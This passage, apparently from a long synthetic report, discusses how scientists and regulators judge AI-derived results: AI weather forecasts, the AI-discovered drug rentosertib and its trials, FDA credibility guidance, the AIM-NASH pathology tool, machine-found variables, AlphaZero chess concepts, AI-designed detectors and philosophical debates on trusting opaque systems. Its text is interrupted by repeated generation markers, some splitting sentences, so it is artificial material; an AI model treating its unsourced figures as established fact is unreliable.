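Forecasters can use these findings without understanding the networks. When the physical model predicts a dangerous storm, they can compare it with the strongest similar storms anywhere in the AI model's training data. If the predicted storm is stronger than all of them, a milder AI forecast should not reassure anyone. This precaution requires a working physical model, and it fails if the physical model underestimates the storm too.

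## AI-discovered drugs and the regulators who judge them

Unlike weather services, drug regulators cannot check their decisions within days, but long before AI they were approving treatments that nobody could explain. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved lithium for mania in 1970, and the drug's American label still describes its mechanism as unknown.

A controlled trial lets regulators judge whether a drug works without knowing how it works or who or what proposed it. Researchers assign patients at random to the drug or a placebo, so the groups should differ only by chance in age, severity of illness and everything else. If one group then does better by more than chance can explain, the drug is the likely cause. Since 1962 American law has required "substantial evidence" of effectiveness from well-controlled studies, but not a known mechanism.

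A convincing explanation of how a drug works is a poor substitute for a trial. In the 1980s doctors gave encainide and flecainide to people who had survived heart attacks, because the drugs suppress irregular heartbeats that can precede sudden death. In a randomised trial, 63 of 755 patients on these drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo.

### London's argument for accuracy over explanation

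In a 2019 article in the *Hastings Center Report*, the philosopher Alex John London argued against requiring medical AI to explain its decisions. Critics had said that doctors should not rely on a system that cannot give reasons, even if it is more accurate than the alternatives. London replied that medicine's own explanations are often incomplete or wrong, and that doctors already use many treatments without knowing why they work. When knowledge of causes is this unreliable, he argued, it matters more that people have verified a method's good results than that anyone can explain them. Insisting on explanations could lead hospitals to choose a less accurate system and harm patients.

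The main objection is that a system can be accurate on past records and still be dangerous to use. Rich Caruana and colleagues described an example in 2015. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One model, a readable list of rules, had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. Patients with asthma did die less often in the records, because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care. Sending them home would have removed the treatment that kept them alive. A neural network was more accurate, but the researchers decided against using it on patients because it might have learned the same pattern, or others like it, without anyone noticing.

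London can answer that the researchers tested the wrong thing. Hospitals wanted to know what would happen if they acted on the predictions, and a randomised trial of that policy would have shown this. His answer seems right, and it means that his comparison with drugs supports only AI systems that have passed a similar test. But patients with asthma might have died in such a trial, while reading the rule took almost no effort. An explanation is therefore useful for catching some errors before a trial, even though the trial is better evidence.

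### Rentosertib

Insilico Medicine's rentosertib is an experimental treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a usually fatal scarring of the lungs with no known cause. AI systems proposed both the molecule and its target. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (2024) reports that a predictive system picked the enzyme TNIK as the target. According to *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop*, the system used a knowledge graph that connected TNIK to the signals behind scarring. A knowledge graph is a network of recorded links between genes, diseases and biological processes.

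Generative AI then designed molecules to block the enzyme. According to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*, the molecule had to form hydrogen bonds with one particular amino acid and have a water-repelling part to fill a deep pocket. The company went from choosing the target to naming a candidate drug in about 18 months, a stage that usually takes three to five years.

People may be unable to work out why the software selected TNIK, but they can understand how a drug against it might work. As *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* explains, TNIK helps to activate fibroblasts, the cells that produce scar tissue, so blocking it might slow the scarring. In 1970, doctors had less of an explanation for how lithium worked. But many earlier targets for IPF also looked plausible and never led to an effective treatment.

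After a safety trial in 78 healthy people, Insilico tested the drug on 71 patients in China. Patients took 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day, 60 mg once a day or a placebo for 12 weeks, and could continue their usual treatment. The trial was double-blind, so neither patients nor doctors knew who was taking what. It ran from April 2023 to August 2024 at 21 hospitals, according to Springer Nature Communities. The trial mainly tested safety, and the drug was generally well tolerated, though some patients had liver problems, diarrhoea or low potassium.

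The researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath, which falls as IPF progresses. It rose by an average of 98.4 mL in the group on 60 mg once a day and fell by 20.3 mL in the placebo group. *TechBio 3.0* notes that the rise exceeds the smallest change that matters to patients, about 80 mL. But each group had only about 18 people. When Zuojun Xu and colleagues published the trial in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025, they gave 95 per cent confidence intervals of 10.9 to 185.9 mL for the drug and −116.1 to 75.6 mL for the placebo. The half-widths are about 87.5 and 95.9 mL, so the difference of 118.7 mL has a margin of roughly

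√(87.5² + 95.9²) ≈ 130 mL.

The true effect could therefore be anything from slightly worse than placebo to about 250 mL better. The 60 mg group was also the best of three, and picking the best of several groups tends to exaggerate an effect. Twelve weeks is short for a disease that progresses over years, and results from China may not apply everywhere. The company has planned a similar trial with 60 patients in the United States. The Chinese trial gave good grounds for a larger one, but it did not show that rentosertib works.

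Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that the first patient had received a dose in a phase 3 trial, the last major stage before a company normally applies for approval. Insilico plans to enrol 320 patients for 52 weeks, again with a placebo group. According to Respiratory Therapy, the main measure will be the yearly decline in forced vital capacity. If half the patients receive the drug, each group will be about nine times as large as in the earlier trial, which would cut the margin of error for the same measurement to about a third. The first patient will not complete the 52 weeks until September 2027, so the full results will come later.

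### When the AI's output is the evidence

In the rentosertib trials, the AI's proposals are hypotheses, tested by how patients' lungs respond to the drug. Regulators have a harder problem when a company submits an AI's output as evidence about a drug. The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) addresses this problem but excludes drug discovery.

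The guidance illustrates its approach with an invented drug that sometimes causes a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The company now wants to use a model to send low-risk participants home. The guidance sets out seven steps, of which the example covers the first three:

1. **Question.** The company states what it wants to know, in this case which participants can safely go home.
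2. **Context of use.** It specifies what the model will do and what other evidence will count. Here the model predicts each person's risk from their characteristics and laboratory results, and nothing else affects the decision.
3. **Model risk.** The company judges how much the decision depends on the model and how bad a wrong decision would be. Both are high here, so the model risk is high.
4. **Plan.** The company plans how to establish that the model is credible. It describes the model and its training data, and tests it on separate data, for example from a different clinical trial. A riskier model needs stricter tests.
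5. **Execution.** It carries out the plan, preferably after discussing it with the FDA.
6. **Documentation.** It reports the results and any departures from the plan.
7. **Adequacy.** The company and the FDA consider whether the model is good enough for this context of use. If it isn't, the company can collect more data, add safeguards, change the model, rely on it less or abandon that use.

In a second invented example, a manufacturer uses AI to check from images whether vials contain the right amount of a drug. A wrong amount could be dangerous, but staff also measure a sample of vials from every batch. Because the decision therefore depends less on the model, the FDA rates the risk as medium.

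The guidance doesn't specify how much evidence is enough. In the first example, suppose the company monitors 300 people whom the model classed as low-risk, and none has the reaction. If the true rate were 1 in 100, the chance of this would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, so the company could be fairly confident that the rate is below 1 in 100. To rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000 with the same confidence, it would need about 3,000 people without a reaction. Whether 300 is enough depends on how much risk is acceptable when the reaction can kill.

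The FDA asks companies to disclose how they built and tested models whose reasoning is hard to follow, but it does not require a reason for each prediction. This is close to London's view, but companies must also show that a model is accurate for a particular context of use.

The guidance is still a non-binding draft. By June 2026 the FDA had received more than 1,400 comments and was still working on a final version, according to RAPS's *DIA*, a report from an industry conference. IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI Credibility Framework* (2026) still described it as a draft in October. Even a final version would only make recommendations, and companies could use another approach that satisfies the law. Bilodeau's *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (2026) reports that the agency's commissioner and its chief AI officer have left, which makes its plans harder to predict. In STAT's *A former AI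 regulator, now in industry* (2026), Tala Fakhouri, a former FDA official who was a contact for the draft, blames both companies and the agency for unnecessary hurdles and points to inconsistencies between FDA divisions. Meanwhile, the agency has had to judge many such models without final guidance, and RAPS reports that it had received about 1,000 submissions with AI elements by June.

### AIM-NASH

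Regulators can also approve a tool once for use in many trials, which they call qualification. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) qualified its first AI tool, AIM-NASH, in March 2025, and the FDA (2025) did the same in December. The tool scores liver biopsies in trials of treatments for MASH, a disease in which fat builds up in the liver and causes inflammation and scarring. (MASH used to be called NASH, and some papers call the tool AIM-MASH.)

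Pathologists score these biopsies by eye and often disagree, so trials commonly rely on a consensus of three. With AIM-NASH, one pathologist examines the biopsy image and accepts or rejects each of the tool's scores. According to the EMA, the developers trained the tool on more than 100,000 annotations by 59 pathologists.

*AI-based automation of enrollment criteria and endpoint assessment in clinical trials* reports that AIM-NASH agreed with expert consensus on the standard scores 82 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent for an average pathologist. Its scores were perfectly reproducible, though a program can also reproduce its mistakes. In *Clinical validation of an AI-based pathology tool* (2024), Pulaski, Harrison, Mehta and colleagues tested pathologists working with the tool, using more than 1,400 biopsies from four trials, according to *Artificial Intelligence-Powered Quality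 Assurance*. Expert pathologists scored inflammation and ballooning (a kind of cell damage) more accurately with the tool than without it, and were no worse at scoring fat and scarring.

The context of use is narrow. The tool assists a pathologist in MASH trials, and the wording agreed in EMA correspondence with the developer also specified one model of slide scanner. The EMA has qualified a "locked" version, which the developer cannot modify, and a major change may require a new qualification. These limits make sense because the evidence comes from using that version in that context.

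Qualification also creates a risk of common-cause error. Suppose a drug clears fat from the liver and the tool mistakes the change in appearance for less scarring. Every trial of similar drugs would then show a false benefit, so comparing the trials would not reveal the error. A pathologist might notice it, but only if they kept checking carefully after hundreds of correct scores.

The same caution applies when the AI finds a benefit that people missed, as it did in some of the trials its developers re-analysed. The tool may be more sensitive than a pathologist, or it may be responding to something that doesn't matter to patients. The best evidence that it tracks the disease is that a finer-grained version of its scores predicted how long patients with advanced scarring went without their disease getting worse.

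### How sure a regulator needs to be

A simple rule shows how the evidence needed depends on the stakes. Let p be the probability that a claim is true, A the cost of adopting it if it is false, and R the cost of rejecting it if it is true. Adopting the claim has an expected cost of (1 − p)A, and rejecting it has an expected cost of pR. Adopting is better when

p > A / (A + R).

The flood calculation in the first section follows the same rule, with a threshold equal to the cost of an evacuation divided by the loss it would prevent.

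Consider the claim that rentosertib slows IPF, and suppose that the small trial made it 40 per cent likely to be true. All the figures here are invented. Insilico could use the claim as a reason to run a phase 3 trial. If the drug doesn't work, the trial wastes money and patients' time, at a cost of 1. If the drug works and nobody runs the trial, patients lose an effective treatment, at a cost of 9. The threshold is

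1 / (1 + 9) = 10 per cent,

so the trial should go ahead.

A regulator could instead use the same claim to let doctors prescribe the drug immediately. If it doesn't work, thousands of patients risk liver damage for nothing, and it becomes harder to recruit people for a trial with a placebo. Let this cost 6. If the drug does work, waiting for phase 3 costs patients a few years of treatment, say 4. The threshold is now

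6 / (6 + 4) = 60 per cent,

and the regulator should wait. The cost of rejection is lower than it would otherwise be because a trial is under way and the regulator can reconsider.

Many people with IPF would not survive that wait and might rate the harm of delay at 14. The threshold would then be 6/20, or 30 per cent, and the same evidence would justify prescribing the drug now. The disagreement would be about how to weigh the harms, so more careful analysis of the existing data could not settle it.

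The FDA's risk ratings cover only part of this calculation. In both of its hypothetical examples, the agency considers the harm from trusting a bad model but not the harm from rejecting a good one, such as keeping people in hospital unnecessarily.

### Who should set the costs

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists cannot avoid value judgements. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on how serious a mistake would be. For example, Rudner argued that we should demand more evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers now call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

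Richard Jeffrey objected in 1956 that scientists could report only the probability and let others decide what to do. In the rentosertib example, Insilico's statisticians would supply the 40 per cent and the regulator would supply A and R. This division of labour is sensible, but Heather Douglas showed in 2000 that judgements about how bad each kind of error would be can enter before anyone calculates a probability. One of her examples was a study of rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic pollutant. Pathologists examined the same liver slides three times between 1978 and 1990 and reported different numbers of tumours. A pathologist who classes borderline slides as cancerous is more likely to overstate the danger and less likely to understate it.

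AIM-NASH makes the same kind of judgement about human livers. Its training determined how it handles borderline biopsies, and this affects every trial that uses it. An agreement rate of 82 per cent doesn't show whether the errors tend to make a drug look better or worse. Regulators should therefore ask for the two error rates separately, since they need both to weigh A against R.

The developer is badly placed to judge how much harm each possible error would do, because it profits if a regulator adopts the claim, while patients suffer most of the harm if the claim is false. A public regulator is better placed, if it publishes its estimates and consults patients, who may accept more risk than officials expect. Patients cannot decide this alone either, because early approval could make it harder to find out whether the drug works for people who fall ill later.

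## Concepts that machines devised: hidden variables, chess ideas and detector designs

A regulator can judge rentosertib without knowing why software picked its target, because doctors were measuring lung capacity long before the software existed. A quantity that a machine has defined has no such independent measure. Researchers have run into this problem in work on pendulums, chess and gravitational-wave detectors, where mistakes do much less harm than in medicine.

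### Variables from video

A double pendulum is one swinging arm hung from the end of another. Physicists describe its motion with four numbers, the angle and angular velocity of each arm. *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a neural network could find such a description from video alone.

Each video frame consists of 49,152 numbers, one for each pixel in each of three colours. The network received two frames at a time, because a single frame doesn't show how fast anything is moving. It learned to predict the next two frames, but first had to compress the two it received into a much shorter list of numbers.

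The researchers then estimated how many numbers were necessary by treating each compressed list as a point in space. If the points lie along a line, doubling the radius of a small ball around one of them roughly doubles the count of neighbours inside. If the points fill a sheet, the count quadruples, and in d dimensions it grows by a factor of 2ᵈ.

Columbia Engineering (2022) reported an estimate of 4.7 for d in the double pendulum. The researchers rounded their estimates to the nearest even number, here 4, because positions and velocities come in pairs. Ordinary rounding would have given 5, so the right answer depended partly on physics that people supplied. The rule has exceptions, such as the wake behind a cylinder in a flowing fluid, for which *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024) lists three variables.

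A second network compressed the list to four numbers, which were still enough to predict the next frames accurately. Two of them loosely followed the angles of the arms. The researchers compared the other two with velocities, energies and various combinations of known quantities, but nothing matched well. They also trained a small network to estimate the familiar quantities from all four numbers together, and its typical error was about 10° for each arm's angle. The four numbers therefore contained much of the usual information, but mixed together.

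The program found 8 variables for a lava lamp and 24 for a fire. Nobody knows the right number for either, so the researchers could say only that the ranking made sense.

### Why prediction cannot choose a framework

When the researchers restarted the program, it found the same number of variables each time, but different ones. Better predictions could not have settled which set was right. Suppose that x completely describes a system and that f gives its next state, so x(t + 1) = f(x(t)). Let g be any invertible map, meaning one that we can undo, and define z = g(x). Then

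z(t + 1) = g(f(g⁻¹(z(t)))).

To predict z, we convert it back to x with g⁻¹, apply the old law f, and convert the result to z with g. The new variable therefore has its own law, g∘f∘g⁻¹, whose predictions always agree with those of f.

A trolley rolls without friction, at position p (in metres) and velocity v (in metres per second). Each second, p becomes p + v, and v stays the same. The variables u = 2p + v and w = p + v preserve all the information, because p = u − w and v = 2w − u. In these variables, the law is that each second u becomes 4w − u and w becomes 3w − u.

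If p = 10 and v = 2, then u = 22 and w = 12. The new law gives u = 26 and w = 14 a second later, which convert back to the correct values, p = 12 and v = 2. Someone who had only used u and w could predict the trolley's motion perfectly without having the concept of velocity. The pendulum's unnamed variables may be mixtures of this kind, though probably much more complicated.

The map g has to be invertible, which rules out some alternative sets of variables. Chen and colleagues suggest that kinetic and potential energy could replace the angle and velocity of a single pendulum, but this doesn't quite work. At a given height and speed, both energies are the same whether the arm is swinging up or down, so we can't use them to predict which way it will go next. If g is also continuous, it cannot change the number of variables, so that number is more informative about the pendulum than any particular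 set of variables is.

### Grue and artefacts

The two descriptions of the trolley always lead to the same predictions about it, so choosing the stranger one causes no errors. *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, describes a more dangerous case. With 2030 as the cutoff, an object is "grue" if someone examines it before then and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the second claim implies that emeralds dug up in 2030 will be blue.

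Someone who grew up with "grue" and its opposite, "bleen", would need a date to define "green", so the date in the definition of "grue" is not enough to make it artificial. Goodman's own answer was to prefer terms that people have often used in past predictions, which he called entrenched. His rule helps little with a machine-made variable, which has no such history. A strict version of the rule would also have held back concepts such as energy when they were new.

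The flood agency's q could be like grue, matching a sound measure of flood risk only until someone builds a dam.

*Understanding Adversarial Examples Requires a Theory of Artefacts for Deep Learning* (Cameron Buckner, 2020) raises a related question about neural networks. An adversarial example is an input, such as a photograph, that someone has altered very slightly to make a network misclassify it. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues altered pictures in this way and gave them the wrong labels, so that a dog altered to make a network classify it as a cat was labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these pictures, and it did far better than chance on ordinary photographs. The alterations, which people can barely see, must therefore have contained real information about how cats appear in photographs.

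Buckner asked whether such features are patterns that scientists should study or artefacts of the way networks process data. An artefact can still be useful. The pitch of an ambulance's siren drops as it passes, although the siren itself has not changed, and someone who knows why can use the drop to measure the ambulance's speed. In deciding whether to adopt a feature, knowing when it will stop working matters more than whether it counts as an artefact.

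### Simplicity, transfer and intervention

Scientists usually prefer the simpler of two descriptions that fit equally well. The trolley's ordinary description is simpler because velocity never changes, whereas u and w both change every second. *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* applies a version of this preference by requiring the variables to change smoothly. The resulting variables trace orderly paths, which makes them easier to study than unconstrained ones, whose paths look disorganised. But many different sets of variables change smoothly, and a simple law can still fail outside the conditions that produced the data.

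Testing a variable on new systems is a better guard against grue-like failures. Velocity works for trolleys and planets, including many that nobody had observed when physicists defined it. Chen and colleagues tested their variables by adding noise to the video and covering parts of it with coloured squares. Predictions that used the variables held up best, but these tests altered only the video, not the pendulum being filmed. Testing on new systems also gives no reason to choose velocity over a mixture such as w, because the mixture works for every other trolley too.

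Intervening on the trolley can sometimes distinguish position and velocity from u and w. A sharp tap changes the trolley's velocity without immediately changing its position. Raising w by 1 while keeping u fixed would require moving the trolley back a metre and adding 2 metres per second to its velocity. This gives people a good reason to prefer position and velocity, though that reason depends partly on the tools they have for moving things.

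Engineers could also test whether q tracks the river's condition by releasing water from an upstream reservoir. If the river rose and q did not change, the agency would have found a flaw in q before it caused a missed evacuation.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Even so, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) reports strong correspondences between human chess concepts and patterns inside the network.

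Other patterns may have no human equivalent. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different chess network. They could detect human ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50 to 65 per cent in its deeper ones. The human ideas become harder to detect in the deeper layers, but this does not show that new ones have replaced them.

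Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for ideas that AlphaZero uses and people do not. They began with positions where a stronger and a weaker version of the program chose different moves. From AlphaZero's search, they took the line of play it chose and some inferior alternatives. The network represents each position as a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers defined a concept as a set of weights on these numbers, as few as possible, that scores the chosen line higher than the alternatives at every step.

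Suppose there were only three activations. In the preferred line they are (2, 1, 5) and then (3, 1, 4), and in the inferior line they are (2, 3, 1) and then (3, 2, 2). The third activation is always higher in the preferred line, so the weights (0, 0, 1) would be enough to tell the lines apart. One of the layers the researchers searched has 16,384 activations.

Weights found in this way may describe a quirk of a single position, so the researchers tested whether each concept could be taught. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than a fifth of the concept's positions. They trained it on some of these positions, tested it on others, and compared it with a copy trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This test eliminated 97.6 per cent of the concepts.

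They then tested each concept for novelty by trying to reconstruct it from patterns in AlphaZero's games and from the same number of patterns in human games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns always gave the closer match, which removed another 27.1 per cent. Fewer than 18 in every 1,000 candidates survived both filters. Because the novelty filter compares games, an idea that grandmasters know but rarely get to play could still pass.

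Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, then tried to learn 13 of the concepts. Each attempted a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
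|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25 to 47 per cent. Scores rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12 for this average, but their counts imply one of at least 0.3 if the concepts are independent. The gain is probably still larger than chance would produce, but by a smaller margin than the paper suggests.

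A bigger problem is that the human experiment had no control group. The grandmasters may simply have learned that the puzzles call for strange moves, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge. A comparison group could have studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions before trying the same final puzzles. The researchers had made a similar comparison when they taught the earlier version of AlphaZero.

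In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to the same square. Several moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop. That trade usually loses, but it works here only because the pawn has moved and left Black's king exposed. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before studying it and two of four afterwards.

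Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't clear what the puzzles for this concept have in common. If the grandmaster did learn it, a person can learn and use a machine's concept that nobody can define. Using such a concept is fairly safe in chess, because a player soon finds out whether it wins games.

### Detectors that a computer designed

Gravitational waves are tiny distortions of space and time, produced by events such as black hole mergers. The LIGO observatory in the United States detects them by comparing laser light from two four-kilometre arms set at right angles. Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023), in *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, used a computer to search for better detector layouts. Caltech Experimental Gravity's *Generative Optical Design* estimates that people had explored perhaps ten fundamentally different layouts in 60 years.

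The researchers started with a grid of beam splitters, each enclosed by four mirrors, and made almost every property adjustable. A perfectly transparent mirror has no effect, so a program can remove a mirror by gradually increasing its transparency. Their program, Urania, ran 1,000 searches in parallel, kept the better designs and deleted parts that made no difference. The work took about 1.5 million processor-hours.

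They compared the designs with Voyager, a proposed successor to the current detectors, after tuning Voyager's settings for the same task, so any remaining advantage had to come from the layout. In simulation, 50 designs outperformed Voyager. The best one for signals from neutron stars that have just merged was 4.1 times as sensitive on average. It could detect the same event 4.1 times as far away, so it would cover about 4.1³ ≈ 69 times the volume of space.

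At first the designs made no sense to the researchers. Rana Adhikari of the California Institute of Technology says in Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* that he would have called one of them ridiculous if a student had proposed it. The team took months to understand that design, which sends light around an extra three-kilometre ring before it reaches the detector. The ring probably reduces quantum noise by a method that Russian theorists had worked out decades earlier but nobody had tried in an experiment.

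Most of the designs that the team examined use another idea. LIGO splits one laser beam between its arms, but these designs give each arm its own laser and combine the light at the corner, where it has two exits. Suppose the laser light has amplitude 1 at one exit and −1 at the other, while the signal has amplitude s at both. If a mirror closes one exit and sends its light out through the other, the laser light cancels and the signal becomes 2s.

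The researchers explained three of the designs in detail and published the whole collection for others to study. They call the neutron-star design the least intuitive of the three. They gave up half its sensitivity to get a version simple enough to explain.

Krenn and colleagues scored each of Urania's designs at 100 frequencies across its range. When they used fewer, the program also produced artefacts, detectors that responded strongly at the tested frequencies but not usefully between them. The researchers could recognise this fault because sensitivity at each frequency is a familiar quantity.

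The main search also left out thermal noise, the random jitter caused by heat. The simplified designs had far too much of it, and the researchers had to re-optimise them with longer distances between mirrors. *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors* (2025) describes a faster search that replaces the simulator with neural networks. An optimiser could exploit the networks' errors too, so any promising design would need another test in the full simulator.

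The detector designs remain proposals. Some could become upgrades to existing observatories if they pass further tests, according to *AI designs 50 gravitational wave detectors that could outperform human-made ones*. A smaller design from Krenn's group, which entangles two particles of light that have never met, has already passed an experimental test. Its arrangement is simpler than the one physicists had known since 1993. Krenn was convinced the design was wrong until a separate mathematical analysis confirmed it. In December 2024, a team led by Xiao-Song Ma of Nanjing University reported that it had built the experiment and that the design worked.

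Although their layouts were new, all these designs consist of lasers, mirrors and other parts that people invented, so physicists could check them within a framework that humans had devised. The physicist Aephraim Steinberg told Quanta Magazine in 2025 that AI had yet to invent new concepts.

### Concepts with no human counterpart

In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) ask whether language models use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. They call these xeno-representations. They think researchers could locate one inside a model, measure when it is active and change it to see what happens, even if they could not say what it means.

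They support the possibility with a counting argument. A property of a model's internal state divides the possible states into those that have it and those that don't. If there are infinitely many states, there are more such divisions than finite descriptions, so some properties have no finite description. Real computers have finitely many states, but the number of divisions is still enormous. Ten on–off units have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states, which can be divided this way in 2¹⁰²⁴ ways, a number with 309 digits.

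This argument shows very little about language models, because it applies equally to the possible states of a river or a rock. Almost all of the divisions are arbitrary. Pierucci and colleagues accept this, and say experiments are needed to find out whether trained models use any divisions that people cannot describe.

Their point about how researchers search is stronger. Researchers usually start with a human idea, such as deception or sentiment, and look for it inside the model, so they will mostly find human ideas even if the model also contains others.

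Pierucci and colleagues propose three criteria for a candidate. Researchers must be able to find it reliably, changing it must affect what the model does, and attempts to describe its meaning must give poor or unstable results. The first two are ordinary experimental standards. The third is harder to interpret, because a failed description may reflect a missing human concept or merely a weak method, and someone may find a good description next year. (Agreement between separately trained models would not settle this, since they could share a distinction that people still lack.)

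People have so far made only modest use of machine-made concepts. Chen and colleagues passed long video predictions through their unnamed variables every few steps, which helped keep the picture from blurring. The grandmasters tried AlphaZero's ideas on a few dozen puzzles. No public agency appears to have based a decision on a concept that its staff could not describe.

Biologists and weather services rely on networks full of unnamed internal quantities, but they adopt only the networks' predictions of atomic positions and rainfall, which they can compare with measurements. Similarly, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis without having to adopt the intermediate definitions in Claude's code.

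## Social criteria: who vouches for a result and who answers for it

The Lean and Mathlib communities put their reputation behind a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that nobody fully understood. Scientists often vouch for one another's work, but normally somebody understands each part of it. Philosophers disagree about whether people can properly vouch for a result that has parts nobody understands.

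### Koskinen's argument

Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, argues that opaque AI breaks the chains of trust that collective science depends on:

1. Scientists depend on colleagues' work that they cannot check themselves, so they have to trust one another.
2. Trust is more than reliance. A climber relies on a rope, but only a person can betray someone. People can therefore trust only those who can answer for their actions.
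3. Scientists may use an instrument they do not understand if somebody they trust understands it and takes responsibility for it. In the same way, people who cross a bridge trust its engineers.
4. Nobody fully understands how some AI systems reach their results, and that includes the developers.
5. Nobody can therefore take full responsibility for these systems. Scientists rely on them blindly, in a way that existing accounts of scientific trust do not cover.

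The second premise matters partly because research involves value judgements. A pathologist who tends to class borderline slides as cancerous can defend that choice to colleagues, but a network may have the same tendency without anyone having chosen it.

Koskinen illustrates the fourth premise with a printed patch, designed by Tom Brown and colleagues, that makes image classifiers label a picture "toaster" whatever else is in it. A scientist would notice a seagull labelled "toaster" but might miss a subtler error.

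The argument applies only when an AI's output is itself the justification for a claim. Koskinen accepts that an opaque system may suggest hypotheses if people justify them separately, as with the 593 spheres. The argument also doesn't apply to the Riemann hypothesis proof, at least as evidence that the theorem is true, because people understand the rules that the kernels apply. It does apply to AlphaFold's predictions and AI weather forecasts.

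### Testing a system without understanding it

In *Of Opaque Oracles*, Ortmann (2025) rejects the third premise and offers AlphaFold 2 as a counterexample. In his view, scientists may rely on an opaque system that nobody understands if trustworthy researchers have shown by proper tests that it is reliable in the relevant context. The history supports him, since the CASP assessors established AlphaFold's accuracy before DeepMind had published its method.

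Ortmann's reply succeeds for the kinds of protein that the tests covered. It does not refute the first two premises, because biologists still have to trust the assessors not to leak structures or favour a team. It also partly answers the worry about value judgements, because assessors can measure how often a system errs in each direction, and an institution can then decide whether to accept that balance.

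An earlier paper helps to explain why the context matters so much. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, argues that deep learning fits neither of the categories scientists already know how to rely on:

- **Instruments.** Mercury expands when it warms, whether or not anyone knows why, and astronomers used telescopes before they understood refraction. A computer simulation has no such physical link to its subject, but people know the principles behind its equations. A neural network has neither advantage.
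- **Experts.** Colleagues can ask an expert for reasons and judge whether they are good ones. Even if a network has reasons, nobody can evaluate them in this way.

Duede also argues that a record of accuracy is not enough. Two networks with equal test scores can behave differently in use, and a test may contain too few rare events to reveal the difference. For example, the version of FourCastNet trained without strong cyclones scored about as well as the others on ordinary weather.

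This objection is strongest when developers test a system on a random sample of their own data, because the sample has the same gaps as the rest. CASP and live weather forecasts are harder tests, but they could not show that a system is reliable for artificially altered proteins or unprecedented storms. Duede therefore narrows what Ortmann's assessors can vouch for, but does not refute him. Duede agrees with Koskinen that familiar accounts do not cover deep learning, but thinks scientists can still be justified in relying on it. He expects much of the justification to come from experiments on the networks.

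### What it takes to answer for a system

In *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, Peters (2024) challenges the step from the fourth premise to the conclusion. Koskinen assumes that taking full responsibility for a system requires understanding everything relevant inside it. Peters proposes the weaker condition that people can design, monitor and control the system so that it follows accepted procedures and is reliable. He adds that Koskinen's condition could excuse developers from responsibility for their own products.

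Peters gives the example of parents, who are usually liable for damage done by a three-year-old whose brain they do not understand. A second example is researchers, who answer for their conclusions without fully understanding their own thinking.

The first example shows that people can answer for harm without understanding its cause. But a parent who pays for a broken window isn't vouching for the child's account of how it broke, and scientists need somebody to vouch for the accounts they adopt.

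The comparison with researchers is more persuasive, though Koskinen had anticipated it. A scientist's hunch can remain opaque because colleagues judge the published argument, which can be sound even if something else convinced the scientist. Peters replies that software can produce similar after-the-fact explanations for a network. But knowing which inputs influenced a network's prediction does not by itself give anyone a reason to believe it.

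Peters is still right that full understanding is too much to ask. ECMWF answered for AIFS by correcting its rain pox fault, even though nobody could follow a forecast step by step. But accepted procedures are not enough on their own. The A-Lab team had a stated rule for counting successes and still mistook known compounds for new ones. Peters's condition includes reliability, so somebody has to test for it, as Ortmann requires.

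An institution that adopts an opaque result needs people who have tested the system and people who will correct or withdraw the result if it fails. In *Foundation models for research*, Bruynseels, Asveld and van den Hoven (2025) recommend using "trust" only for people and organisations and "reliance" for models, to keep it clear who is responsible.

### Authorship and disclosure

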